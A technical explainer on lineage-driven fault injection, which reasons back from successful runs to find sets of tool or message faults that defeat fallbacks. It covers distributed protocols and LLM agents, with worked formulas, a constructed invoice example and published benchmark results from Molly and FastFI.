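# What a successful agent run depended on, and which faults defeat its fallbacks

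## Background: tool faults, fallbacks and reasoning back from success

Lineage-driven fault injection is a method for testing whether a computer system keeps working when parts of it fail. A tester starts from a run that succeeded, works out which steps the success depended on, and looks for a small set of faults that would have broken every known route to success. The tester then runs the system again with those faults. If it fails, the tester has found a weakness. If it succeeds, it has used a route the tester did not know about, and the tester adds that route and searches again. Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein introduced the method in 2015 for distributed systems, in which many machines cooperate by exchanging messages.

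AI agents raise the same problem. An agent that looks up records or books travel depends on outside services, and those services time out, refuse access or return the wrong thing. Agents often finish the task anyway, but a success doesn't show whether the agent had several other ways to get the answer or had just used its last one.

### Agents, traces and faults

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request, for instance a database query with its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and either calls another tool or gives its answer. The trace of a run records, in order, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their arguments, and the results and errors that came back.

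A fault here is a deliberate failure or corruption of one tool call or of a resource behind it. Testers usually inject faults at the point where a tool's result returns to the model. The workbench in *AgentCheck* (2026) routes every tool call through the testing software before the result reaches the agent, so the same software can record the trace and replace a real response with a faulty one.

Some faults go away when the agent tries again. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats timeouts, network errors and locked databases as transient, and in its experiments retrying after one succeeds half the time. Its persistent faults, such as denied permissions and malformed output, recur on every retry, so the agent has to switch tools, find the data elsewhere or report that it cannot get the data. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds intermittent faults, which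 come and go over a random number of calls.

A timeout is a visible fault because the agent receives an error or at least notices that no response came. A silent fault looks like a normal result. In one experiment, *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) replaces a correct tool output with one that is plausible and valid in form but wrong. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a message between agents that loses required evidence in a partial delivery but still parses, so the receiving agent carries on. Even a visible fault can be ambiguous. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent that updates a support ticket and never receives the response. Retrying may apply the update twice, but moving on may leave the ticket unchanged.

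Faults have many causes, but the caller sees only a few effects. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon reduce these effects to explicit errors, corrupted responses and delay, and suggest injecting only delay, since ordinary unit tests can cover the other two. Their 2017 advice concerns conventional services, where a programmer has written the code that handles a bad response. It probably does not carry over to agents, because the model does much of the handling and a unit test cannot determine how it will react to a corrupted result.

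Before testing, the tester must choose a fault model: which faults may occur, how many, and for how long. Without such limits, a tester could defeat any non-trivial distributed program by dropping every necessary message, as Alvaro (2015) notes in *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems*. Likewise, a tester who blocks all of an agent's tools learns nothing about its fallbacks. Alvaro's fault model sets the limits with three numbers. For example, ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ allows runs of up to six rounds, message loss only in the first four, and at most one crashed machine. The two rounds without message loss give the program time to recover.

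The tester also needs an outcome check, which decides whether a run succeeded. Benchmarks can automate this check. Each of the 30 tasks in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* has an answer that a program can verify. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) accepted only tasks with an executable sequence of correct calls. This requirement and two other filters cut the candidate tasks from 400 to 312. Most real work has no such answer key. A poor check is especially damaging here, because the tester reasons back from the runs that passed it.

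A fallback is an alternative route to a result. A designed fallback is one that engineers wrote into the software in advance. In a typical example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), when the main search service fails, the harness tries a backup search, then cached results, and tells the model that search is unavailable only if both fail. If either works, the harness need not report the failure to the model. An improvised fallback is one that the agent comes up with during the run, such as recovering a missing price from an old email.

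### Too many combinations to try

If a run has *n* points at which a fault could occur, there are 2^*n* possible sets of faults, because each point either gets a fault or does not. Ten points give 1,024 sets, few enough to test them all. Thirty points give about 1.07 billion, which would take 34 years to test at one second per run. Real systems reach that size. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,497 distinct requests in an hour of Alibaba traffic data that each made more than 30 calls to other services, although 83% of requests made ten or fewer. The formula 2^*n* also assumes that each point can fail in only one way. With nine kinds of fault possible at every point, there are 10^*n* sets.

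Injecting one fault at a time takes few runs, and many studies do it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* has one clean run per task and one run for each fault type that fits the task. This design can expose single points of failure, but it misses failures that occur only when a fallback also fails, so testers learn less from it when a system has better fallbacks. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a request that can get its data from a cache or a database and fails only when both are faulty.

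Random injection produces combinations of faults, but seldom the ones that matter. In its faulty runs, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) randomly injects a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. If a failure requires faults on three particular calls, and the draws are independent, the chance of getting all three in one run is 0.2³ = 0.008, or one in 125. The benchmark runs two trials per configuration, which may be enough to measure average reliability under stress, as it intends, but is too few to search for rare combinations. Retries lower the chance further because each retry gets a new draw.

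Raising the rate would make those three faults coincide more often. At 0.5, the highest rate in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, they would coincide in one run out of eight. But about half of the other calls would also fail at that rate, so the tester could not easily tell which faults had mattered.

Kafka, a widely used distributed message queue, keeps copies of each message on several machines. In an early version, two faults together could lose a message that had been confirmed to its sender. A network fault cut two of three machines off from the third, the leader, which accepts new messages. The leader then treated itself as the only copy, confirmed a message, and crashed. Either fault alone would have been harmless. Alvaro ran a random injector on a model of this system and needed 1,183 runs on average to hit the bug, compared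 with 38 for the lineage-driven prototype. The prototype needed fewer runs on six of the seven faulty programs in the comparison. On the seventh, a protocol for committing database transactions, it took 55 runs on average and random injection took 41.

The remaining option is to let experts choose the faults. Alvaro and Tymon describe how specialists at companies such as Netflix studied records of normal operation, talked to the engineers behind each service, and built a mental picture of how the system handled failures. They then chose experiments to test the weak spots it revealed. This works, but the picture stays in one person's head and goes out of date as the software changes. Lineage-driven fault injection is an attempt to automate that reasoning.

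### Asking how the good result came about

Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, base their method on two ideas. The first is that fault tolerance is redundancy, meaning that a system tolerates a set of faults exactly when it has enough alternative ways to reach the expected result despite them. Anyone who knew all of those ways could work out which faults the system would survive.

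The second idea is to start from a success. Alvaro and colleagues ask how the system produced it and which faults could have prevented it. Starting from the system's initial state and asking whether anything bad could ever happen would give the search no direction. Working back from a success limits the search to faults that affect the steps that produced it. If a set of faults leaves one complete route intact, the system should still succeed by that route, so the method saves work by letting the tester skip that experiment.

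The reasoning comes from database research. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates it with a query that lists travel agencies offering boat tours, with their phone numbers. The agency BayTours has an entry in the table of agencies and offers two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. Its agency entry and either tour are enough to put it in the result. Deleting one tour therefore leaves BayTours in the result, but deleting both tours, or the agency entry, removes it.

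In fault injection, calls and data take the place of records, and faults take the place of deletions. A support is a set of calls and data sufficient to produce the outcome. A cut is a set of faults that breaks every support known so far. It remains a hypothesis until the system runs again under those faults and fails, and is then called a confirmed cut.

This method assumes that a route that worked once will work again under the same conditions. Without that assumption, the tester can't justify skipping the experiment. Alvaro and Tymon list this assumption as a shortcoming even for conventional distributed systems, where timing varies from run to run. Language models add more variation, because the same model can choose different tools on the same task.

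### From databases to agents

Cheney and colleagues credit Cui and co-workers with one of the first formal definitions of lineage, the set of input records that contributed to a result. They credit Buneman and co-workers with refining it to keep alternative sets of records separate. Molly, the 2015 prototype, applied this to simulated distributed programs by turning these alternative sets into a logical formula for an automatic solver. In 2016 Alvaro and colleagues reported an adaptation for live traffic at Netflix, which found 11 critical failures in just under 200 experiments on a request with roughly 2^100 possible fault scenarios. Later work concentrated on microservices, applications made of many small services that call one another. Tan and colleagues trace this work from Netflix through IntelliFI and MicroFI, which rank and prune the candidate faults, to their own FastFI, which has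 a faster solver. By late 2026 agent researchers were also citing the method. Xu mentions it in one clause as related work, as do Zhou and colleagues.

Agent researchers seem only to have cited the method. Seven searches on 6 December 2026, six of a preprint server and one of the open web, found no system that runs the whole method on language-model agents. The searches may have missed a paper, especially one that uses different vocabulary. Each of the closest matches lacks part of the method.

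Tools for running such tests exist. The toolkit in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records traces and injects faults in one setup, and can rerun the same workflow under different faults, but it takes the faults from a configuration rather than from an analysis of a successful run. *Bench2Robust* (2026) comes closer to testing redundancy by blocking either one tool in a group of interchangeable ones or every viable path at once. However, its algorithm receives the groups and paths as inputs, whereas the lineage-driven method has to discover them.

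*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) derives its faults from successes. It compares several reference solutions to a task, treats the tools common to all of them as critical, and removes those tools to create tasks that an agent cannot complete. A check confirmed that the selected tools were critical in 94.7% of instances. This method searches for cuts of size one, meaning single tools whose removal blocks every reference solution. It would miss a cache and a database that can replace each other, since neither appears in every solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, judges that the 2015 principle of choosing faults by reasoning backward from the outcome transfers to coding agents, but it recommends the principle without testing it.

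### A constructed example: an invoice in euros

The following task is constructed, and small enough to work through by hand. An agent must report the total of a customer's invoice in euros, and the invoice is in US dollars. The agent has five tools: C looks up customers, B queries the billing service, W queries a data warehouse, F returns exchange rates and S searches the web. Its first run goes like this:

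| Step | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Call C with the customer's name | Customer number |
| 2 | Call B with the customer number | Timeout |
| 3 | Call B again with the same number | Invoice total in dollars |
| 4 | Call S for the billing service's documentation | A page that the agent never uses |
| 5 | Call F for the dollar-to-euro rate | Exchange rate |
| 6 | Answer | Invoice total in euros |

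The outcome check compares the reported figure with the correct total at the correct rate, and this run passes. The timeout in step 2 was a visible, transient fault, and the retry resolved it. Since every call only reads data, calling B twice did no harm, unlike a second update to Xu's support ticket.

With five tools, each either working or blocked for the whole run, there are 32 combinations, so a tester could try them all. A longer task would have too many to try, and the tester would have to use the trace to choose among them. This trace contains nothing about W. If the warehouse holds a copy of the invoice, the agent may have had a second source for the total, but B recovered before the agent had any reason to look for one.

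## From lineage graph to minimal fault sets

The invoice agent needed the customer number, the dollar total and the exchange rate to answer. It didn't need the web page from step 4, so a fault in the web search alone would not have spoiled the answer. A lineage graph records these dependencies for a whole run. A few mechanical rules turn the graph into a logical formula, and each solution is a set of faults that would have broken every route in the graph.

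The rules are easiest to follow in the setting Alvaro devised them for, where a few machines store facts and send each other messages.

### Supports and cuts

A lineage graph has two kinds of node. A fact node stands for something that was true during the run, such as machine *c* holding a certain record at time 3. A derivation node stands for one use of a program rule to produce a fact from other facts, called its premises. Edges lead from each fact to the derivations that produced it, and from each derivation to its premises. Any one of a fact's derivations is enough to make it true, but a derivation needs all of its premises.

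We find a support by tracing back from the outcome, choosing one derivation for it and one for each premise, until we reach facts that no rule produced. The facts collected on the way are sufficient for the outcome, and other choices give other supports. Alvaro and colleagues give the example of a storage system that has kept a write safe. The graph branches because the system replicates its data, which gives the write several reasons to have survived.

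Faults remove facts at the bottom of the graph. Molly, Alvaro's prototype, keeps a table with one row for every sender, receiver and time, and any rule that sends a message has the matching row among its premises. Molly models a lost message by deleting one row, and a crashed machine by deleting all its rows from that time on. These deletions are like the deletion of a boat tour in the BayTours example. Alvaro and Tymon describe the tester's question in the same database terms, as asking which changes to the base data would change the result.

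A cut removes at least one fact from every known support. It is minimal if dropping any one of its faults would leave some support intact. Minimal cuts can differ in size. Tan and colleagues give the example of a shopping-cart request with two routes. The call API₁ is on both routes, while API₂ is only on one and API₃ only on the other. {API₁} is a minimal cut, and so is {API₂, API₃}, because neither of its faults is enough alone.

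### From the graph to a formula

The formula has one variable for each possible fault, which is true if the fault happens. O(*x*,*y*,*t*) means that the network loses the message that *x* sends to *y* at time *t*, and C(*x*,*t*) means that *x* crashes at time *t*. Four rules build the formula, working down from the outcome:

- A fact fails only if all its derivations fail, so the rule joins their formulas with "and" (∧).
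- A derivation fails if any of its premises fails, so the rule joins their formulas with "or" (∨).
- A message fails if the network loses it or if its sender crashes at or before the time of sending.
- An input that cannot fail contributes the constant "false".

Alvaro's printed pseudocode has "true" in the last case, which must be a slip for "false". A single "true" makes a whole "or" true, so the derivation would count as broken even when no fault had happened. With "false", the result depends only on the other premises.

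Suppose that *a* and *b* both hold a record at the start. Machine *b* sends it to *c* at time 1, *a* sends it to *c* at time 2, and the outcome is that *c* has the record. This fact has two derivations, so it fails only if both do. The first needs *a* to hold the record, which cannot fail, and *a*'s message to arrive. The second needs the same of *b*. Apart from the order of its terms, the result is a formula that Alvaro uses as an illustration:

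(C(*a*,1) ∨ C(*a*,2) ∨ O(*a*,*c*,2)) ∧ (C(*b*,1) ∨ O(*b*,*c*,1))

Each bracket, or clause, lists the faults that would break one support. A minimal solution, or cut, takes one fault from each clause, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 minimal cuts. Losing *a*'s message and also crashing *a* adds nothing, since either fault alone breaks the first support.

Supports often share a weak point. Change the example so that *a* alone holds the record at the start and sends it to *b* and *c* at time 1, and *c* forwards a copy to *b* at time 2. The outcome is now that *b* has the record, and the formula becomes:

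(O(*a*,*b*,1) ∨ C(*a*,1)) ∧ (O(*a*,*c*,1) ∨ C(*a*,1) ∨ O(*c*,*b*,2) ∨ C(*c*,1) ∨ C(*c*,2))

A crash of *a* at time 1 appears in both clauses, so it is a cut by itself. The other four minimal cuts each combine the loss of *a*'s message to *b* with one of the four remaining faults in the second clause.

The crash of *a* is a poor test, though, because it leaves no surviving machine with the record. A broadcast protocol guarantees only that if one surviving machine has the record, they all do. Molly lets the tester write such a guarantee as a precondition and a postcondition, and looks for faults that make the postcondition false while the precondition still holds.

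### Limits on the adversary

Neither formula contains a negated variable, so adding faults to a solution always gives another solution. If every support uses at least one thing that can fail, the set of all possible faults is a solution. An adversary who can inject any set of faults can therefore always find a solution, and the formula can be unsatisfiable only if the fault model rules out some sets of faults.

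Alvaro's failure specification limits the faults with the three numbers in ⟨6, 4, 1⟩, which he calls EOT (end of time, the last round), EFF (end of finite failures, the last round with message loss) and Crashes. EFF is always below EOT, and setting it to zero leaves crashes as the only faults. The solver receives these limits as extra constraints: no message sent after EFF is lost, no machine crashes twice, and at most the stated number of machines crash. Alvaro treats crashes as permanent and leaves out machines that restart with their memory gone and machines that send false data, so Molly cannot represent a silent fault such as a plausible wrong value.

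Different limits leave different numbers of minimal cuts in the first example, where *a* and *b* each send the record to *c*:

| Message loss allowed | Crashes allowed | Minimal cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Times 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Times 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Time 1 only | 1 | 2 |
| Time 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| None | 2 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

An unsatisfiable formula proves that every allowed combination of faults leaves at least one support whole, though not always the same one, which is enough for the program to succeed. Alvaro makes the stronger claim that there is some proof of the outcome that no allowed combination can break. The last row of the table is a counterexample, because a crash of *a* breaks one support and a crash of *b* breaks the other.

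A single run can therefore be enough to show that no allowed combination of faults defeats a program. In one of Alvaro's broadcast programs, every machine that has the record keeps sending it to all the others in every round. If message losses end at time 2 and at most one machine crashes, the lineage of one fault-free run has enough supports to make the formula unsatisfiable, so the tester doesn't need to inject any faults.

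Users rarely have to pick the limits. Molly starts with no message loss and lengthens the simulation until the program does something non-trivial. It then raises EFF step by step. If a failure appears, Molly raises EOT to check whether the program recovers given more time. If EFF reaches EOT − 1 without a failure, it raises both. When the time budget runs out, Molly reports either the smallest limits that produced a failure or the largest it covered without one.

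### The hitting set problem

Finding minimal cuts is an old problem in combinatorics, where it is known as finding minimal hitting sets. Given a family of sets, a hitting set contains at least one element of each, and it is minimal if it contains no smaller hitting set. *Efficient Algorithms for Dualizing Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2011) gives the family {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3,4} as an example. The set {1,3,4} hits all three but is not minimal, because {1,3} also hits them all. {2,3} is minimal. In fault injection, each support becomes the set of faults that would break it, and a cut is a hitting set for these sets. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) state in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* that, for a formula of this shape, the variables that are true in a minimal solution form a minimal hitting set, and every minimal hitting set arises this way.

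The number of supports is a poor guide to the number of cuts. Suppose a task needs ten pieces of data and each is available from two independent sources. The task has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 supports, one for each way to choose the sources, but only ten minimal cuts, one for each piece of data with both its sources down. In contrast, a task with four separate routes of 30 calls each has only four supports but 30⁴ = 810,000 minimal cuts. Building a few independent routes is good practice for reliability, but it gives the solver this second kind of problem.

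Since the list of answers can be so long, theorists measure the work against the combined size *N* of the family and the list. The best known general algorithm for checking that a list is complete dates from 1996 and takes *N*^O(log *N* / log log *N*) steps, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that no polynomial algorithm exists if a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, needs exponential time, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis states. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) cites refutations of that hypothesis by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude, so the proof no longer rules out a polynomial algorithm. Elbassioni's *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (2026) proves without the hypothesis that the 1996 algorithm and a simpler related one both take more than polynomial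 time on some inputs, but a different algorithm could still do better.

Testers can mostly avoid this worst case because they want small cuts. To find every cut of at most *k* faults, a solver can take any unbroken support, try each of its faults in turn, and repeat with the next unbroken support. If no support has more than *V* faults, this gives at most *V*^*k* branches. With 30 calls per route and at most two faults, the limit is 900 branches.

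### What a cut can prove

To make the program fail, a set of faults must cut every support seen so far. If one support stayed intact, its messages would arrive and its rules would fire as before, so the program would still succeed.

The converse fails, because the graph contains only the routes that the run used. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019), which introduced the tool IntelliFI, gives an example with four services: API, Review, Rating and PlayList. A normal run uses a single route through all four, so each service alone is a minimal cut. The example then injects a fault into Rating, and the request switches to a cache of ratings that the first run did not need. There are now two routes, so {Rating, Rating cache} replaces {Rating} as a minimal cut. The other three cuts remain because both routes use those services.

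Each newly discovered support adds a clause to the formula. The new clause may rule out old cuts, but it never rules out a set of faults that actually defeats the program, because such a set breaks the new support too. In the example, the true cut {Rating, Rating cache} contains the first guess, {Rating}.

Alvaro claims two properties for the method. One is soundness, which means that every fault set it reports makes the program fail. Guaranteeing this takes little extra work, because the method runs the program under each candidate fault set and reports only those that prevent the successful outcome. Alvaro and colleagues kept the same rule at Netflix because many of the solver's suggestions cause no error that a user would see.

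In Alvaro's theorem, completeness means that for every minimal set of faults *D* that stops the outcome, the method reports a confirmed cut *D′* that contains *D*. The reported set can be larger, for instance because a crash removes all of a machine's later messages when losing one would have been enough. Alvaro proves the theorem by induction over the graph. For programs without negated premises, the main idea is that *D* must break every support in the graph to stop the outcome, so it satisfies the formula. The algorithm in the proof runs the program under every solution of the formula, including those that are not minimal, so it will try *D*. A tool that tries only minimal solutions reaches the larger cuts by adding each new support and solving again.

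The guarantee covers one program on one input, up to a fixed number of rounds and within the failure specification. It also requires repeated runs to behave the same way. Molly enforces this by simulating the network and delivering messages in a fixed order, so it misses bugs that depend on timing.

### When a step depends on something not happening

So far, faults have only removed events, but they can also cause new ones, because many fallbacks start when something fails to arrive. In one of Alvaro's programs, a machine resends a record until it receives an acknowledgement, so losing the acknowledgement makes it send the record again. Likewise, the invoice agent called the billing service a second time because the first call had returned no total.

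A step with a negated premise needs some fact to be absent. A lineage graph contains facts that were true, so it doesn't record why another fact was missing, and this can hide a cut. Suppose a harness calls a backup search only if the main search returns nothing, and skips the main search whenever a monitor warns that its index is out of date. In the recorded run, the warning arrives and the backup supplies the right answer. If the warning is lost, the main search returns an outdated page, the harness never calls the backup, and the answer is wrong. Losing the warning is therefore a cut of size one. But the recorded support consists of the backup's result and the absence of a main result, and nothing in the graph connects that absence to the warning.

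Molly offers three ways to deal with this. The first is to ignore negated premises, which is quick and harmless for programs that have none, but can miss bugs like the lost warning. The second is to add facts to the graph that represent what was absent at a given place and time. Alvaro reports that this seems to work well in practice.

The third option is the cautious one, and the completeness proof relies on it. Molly uses the program's rules to find existing facts that could have prevented the absent one. It includes any earlier fact that leads to the absent one through an odd number of negations. The warning is included because there is one negation between it and the main search's result. Some of the listed facts may have had no influence. Each of those can lead to extra test runs, but not to a false report, because Molly still tests every candidate.

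This third option depends on having the program's rules. Molly can trace every path from one fact to another because its programs are collections of explicit if-then rules. An agent's harness may have such rules, but nobody can list the conditions under which a language model will retry.

### How long the solving takes

For large services, solving the formula can take longer than running the tests. Tan and colleagues tested Z3, the general-purpose solver that earlier tools used, on a request with four routes of 30 calls each. It took more than 164,661 seconds, nearly 46 hours, compared with about 5,800 seconds for 20 calls per route. Z3 returns one minimal solution at a time, and the tool then adds a clause to exclude that solution and restarts the search. If the four 30-call routes share no calls, listing every minimal solution requires 810,000 repetitions.

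Their own tool, FastFI, finds the solutions in a single depth-first search. It keeps one bit for each clause, set to 1 while no chosen fault breaks the route that the clause represents. At each step it takes an unbroken route, tries a fault in each of its calls in turn, and clears the bits of all routes that fault breaks. When all bits are 0, the chosen faults form a cut, which FastFI keeps only if every fault in it is necessary.

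Tan and colleagues illustrate the search with (A ∨ B) ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ D) and a limit of two faults. The search begins with the last clause, so it must choose A or D. Choosing A also breaks the first clause, which leaves only (B ∨ C), and the search finds {A, B} and {A, C}. Choosing D leaves the first two clauses. Adding B breaks both and gives {B, D}. Adding C instead reaches the limit with (A ∨ B) unbroken, so the search abandons that branch. All three cuts are minimal.

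To save more time, FastFI records the fewest faults with which it has reached each pattern of bits, and abandons any branch that later reaches the same pattern with more. As printed, this rule can lose solutions within the size limit, although Tan and colleagues say that their pruning rules lose none. For example, the minimal cuts of (P ∨ X) ∧ (Q ∨ X) ∧ R are {X, R} and {P, Q, R}. If the search tries X first, it reaches the state where only R remains after one fault. When it later reaches the same state through P and Q, after two faults, it stops and never finds {P, Q, R}. The rule is safe for finding a smallest cut but not for finding all minimal ones.

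In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues tested requests to four sample applications and gave each service between two and six identical copies as fallbacks. FastFI cut the average total time for fault injection by 76.12% compared with IntelliFI, the fastest of three earlier tools:

| Average per request | IntelliFI | FastFI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault injections | 604 | 163 |
| Time spent solving | 2,243 s | 137 s |
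| Total time | 20,800 s | 4,967 s |

Faster solving accounts for only about 2,100 of the 15,800 seconds saved, or 13%. Most of the rest came from running fewer tests. FastFI discards old candidates whenever a new route changes the formula, while the earlier tools keep testing some that are no longer cuts. FastFI also starts with single faults and raises the limit on the number of faults only when it runs out of candidates. With a fixed limit, it needed 517 injections on average.

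FastFI's solver saves more time when the routes overlap less. When Tan and colleagues replaced only the solver with Z3, solving took 2.75 times as long on the sample applications, where two routes shared about 41% of their calls on average. In a simulated system whose routes shared at most about 5%, FastFI's solver averaged 0.28 seconds and Z3 averaged 1,834 seconds. Two leading solvers from the 2025 SAT Competition were much slower than Z3 on the sample applications, although they solve single hard formulas faster. Like Z3, they had to start again for every solution.

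Any of these solvers would easily handle an agent with five tools, like the one in the invoice example. The expense is in the test runs, because each one requires a new series of paid model calls. FastFI's reduction from 604 injections to 163 therefore matters more for agents than its faster search.

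## Finding fallbacks that a successful run did not use

Most fallbacks don't appear in a trace until something fails. The invoice agent's trace looks the same whether or not the warehouse holds a copy of the invoice, so the solver would list a billing fault as a cut of size one. That would be wrong if the agent could fall back on a warehouse copy.

Some redundancy is visible in a successful run, such as the copies that a storage system makes of every record, but making those copies uses resources every time. Other fallbacks, such as a retry after a timeout or a cache that replaces a failed service, use few resources until something breaks, but they do not appear in a successful run. To find them, a tester has to break the known routes and see what the system does next.

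### A contest over a broadcast protocol

Alvaro explains the search as a match between a programmer and an adversary. The programmer submits a program that must deliver a record from machine A to machines B and C. The adversary watches it run, picks some faults, and watches it run again with those faults. The adversary may drop messages sent at times 1 and 2, and may crash one machine. If one surviving machine ends up with the record and another does not, the programmer loses the round and may submit a better program. If the adversary runs out of faults to try, the programmer wins.

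In the first program, A sends the record once to each of the others. B's copy depends on a single message, so the adversary drops that message and wins.

The programmer then makes A send the record again in every round. This is redundancy in time, because any one of several attempts is enough. The adversary can't win by dropping messages alone, since it has to stop dropping them after time 2 and A keeps sending. But every attempt comes from A, so the adversary can drop A's first message to B, let the one to C through, and then crash A. C then has the record, but B never gets it.

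The third program adds redundancy in space, meaning that different machines can supply the record. Every machine that has the record keeps sending it to all the others. One fault-free run of this program was enough to rule out every allowed combination of faults, so the adversary stops without injecting any.

But that program is wasteful because it never stops sending. In the fourth program, each machine resends the record only until it receives an acknowledgement. When nothing goes wrong, the acknowledgements arrive and the resending stops, so the lineage graph for B's copy shows few routes. The adversary can break every route in the graph by dropping A's message to B at time 1 and either A's message to C at time 1 or C's message to B at time 2.

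The adversary tries this, and the program still succeeds. The machines get no acknowledgement for the lost messages, so they send them again, and the record reaches B in a message that the first run did not contain. In one attempt, the adversary drops the messages to B from both A and C, then crashes C. A still has no acknowledgement, so it resends the record and B gets it. New routes appear each time the adversary cuts the old ones, until it has no allowed faults left and the programmer wins.

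The last program is a textbook protocol in which each machine forwards the record to all the others, but only the first time the record arrives. This works if machines can crash but the network loses nothing. Here the network can lose messages, so the adversary drops A's message to B and then the copies that C forwards, and no machine sends them again.

Alvaro describes the last two programs, the fourth and fifth, as having redundancy in space but not in time. The fourth survives everything the adversary is allowed to do, but three dropped messages defeat the fifth. The programs differ in what they do after a loss, which a run without losses can't show.

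### The inject-and-learn loop

Molly plays the adversary automatically:

1. Run the program without faults and check that it succeeds.
2. Extract the lineage of the outcome and add its supports to the formula.
3. Solve the formula for a cut that the fault model allows and no earlier run has tested.
4. Run the program again with those faults.
5. If the outcome check fails, record a confirmed cut. If the run succeeds, go back to step 2 with the lineage of the new run.

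The search ends when no untested cut remains or time runs out. Molly can also stop at the first failure, while later tools such as FastFI keep collecting confirmed cuts. A success in step 5 should always reveal a new support, because the faults broke all the old ones. If the run seems to have used an old support, either the injection didn't work or the lineage was wrong.

When each call in a request has several interchangeable copies of a service behind it, every run that survives adds at least one more copy to the formula. The number of runs needed should therefore grow roughly with the total number of copies, not with the number of combinations. Some of the measurements by Tan and colleagues fit this well. For a hotel search with five calls, FastFI needed 23 injections with four copies of each service (20 in all) and 31 with six copies of each (30 in all). Other measurements fit less well.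 The home page of a shopping application also made five calls with four copies behind each, but it needed 40 injections.

The same hotel search shows the danger of guessing the size of the cuts in advance. With a fixed limit of two or three faults per test, Tan and colleagues found nothing, because each service had four copies and at least one always survived. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the request was safe. With a limit of four, they found all five cuts in 361 injections, but with a limit of six they needed 2,816 to find the same five.

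FastFI also skips any set of faults that contains a confirmed cut. This does no harm, since the cut is already on the list and a larger set containing it can't be minimal. FastFI's rationale is that extra faults cannot undo a failure, but sometimes they can. In the earlier backup search example, losing only the monitor's warning leads to a wrong answer, but if the main search also fails, the harness calls the backup and the answer is right.

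### What Molly found

Alvaro ran Molly on 14 programs. It found failures in seven and none in the other seven, within the limits of the search. For the seven that failed, he compared Molly with an injector that picked faults at random. Both used the same simulator and fault model, so they differed only in how they chose faults. The figures for the random injector are averages over 25 searches.

| Program | Possible fault combinations | Runs to first failure, random | Runs to first failure, Molly |
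| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast, sent once | 4.10 × 10³ | 4.08 | 2 |
| Broadcast, A resends | 4.07 × 10⁴ | 75.24 | 3 |
| Broadcast, textbook version | 2.62 × 10⁵ | 116.16 | 5 |
| Two-phase commit | 24 | 5.48 | 2 |
| Two-phase commit with questions between participants | 36 | 8.56 | 3 |
| Three-phase commit | 2.43 × 10²⁶ | 40.60 | 55 |
| Kafka replication | 1.85 × 10²⁵ | 1,183.12 | 38 |

The three commit protocols let several machines agree on whether to commit or abort a database transaction. In two-phase commit, a coordinator collects votes from the other machines and announces the result. If it crashes in between, the other machines wait indefinitely and keep their data locked. The second protocol lets them ask one another for the result, which doesn't help if the coordinator crashed before telling any of them.

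Three-phase commit adds another round of messages and uses timeouts so that no machine waits forever. Molly found a run in which the timeouts lead to a wrong decision. One participant crashes, so the coordinator decides to abort. The network then loses the coordinator's messages to the other two participants, which time out, assume the coordinator has crashed, and commit. The coordinator has now aborted a transaction that two participants have committed, which is arguably worse than waiting.

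Database researchers already knew about these weaknesses, and Alvaro and Tymon credit Kyle Kingsbury with first finding the Kafka bug by hand. The experiment therefore tested whether Molly could rediscover them quickly.

The Kafka bug best shows what lineage adds. A confirmed message should survive the crash of one machine because others hold copies. Machine *b* holds a copy because the leader sent it one, and the leader did so because *b* was on its list of up-to-date machines. Machine *b* was on that list because a separate membership service had recently received reports from it showing that it was alive. Those reports are therefore part of the message's lineage, although they carry none of its data. Dropping them from both *b* and *c* takes both machines off the list, and the leader then holds the only copy. A random injector is no more likely to drop these reports than any other traffic.

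The 38 runs do not include all the human work, however. Alvaro wrote the Kafka model himself, in 18 lines. He suspected that the bug lay between the replication protocol and the membership service, so he modelled the protocol in detail and reduced the service to a single abstract machine. Someone without that suspicion might have needed several models.

Three-phase commit has 13 times as many possible fault combinations as Kafka, but random testing made it fail in fewer runs. The average was 40.6, which suggests that about one random fault set in 41 causes a failure, compared with one in 1,183 for Kafka. The size of the search space is therefore a poor guide to how hard a bug is to find. If many different fault sets cause a failure, a tester can pick fault sets at random instead of extracting lineage.

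Random testing can't show that a program is free of such failures unless it tries every combination. Here Molly has a much clearer advantage. Alvaro gave it 120 seconds per program to raise the limits as far as it could, and published figures for five of the programs that survived:

| Program | Rounds reached | Possible fault combinations | Molly's runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast, everyone resends | 11 | 8.07 × 10¹⁸ | 11 |
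| Broadcast with acknowledgements | 8 | 3.08 × 10¹³ | 673 |
| Paxos (agreement among machines) | 7 | 4.81 × 10¹¹ | 173 |
| Bully (election of a leader) | 10 | 1.26 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| Flux (paired data processing) | 22 | 6.20 × 10⁷⁶ | 187 |

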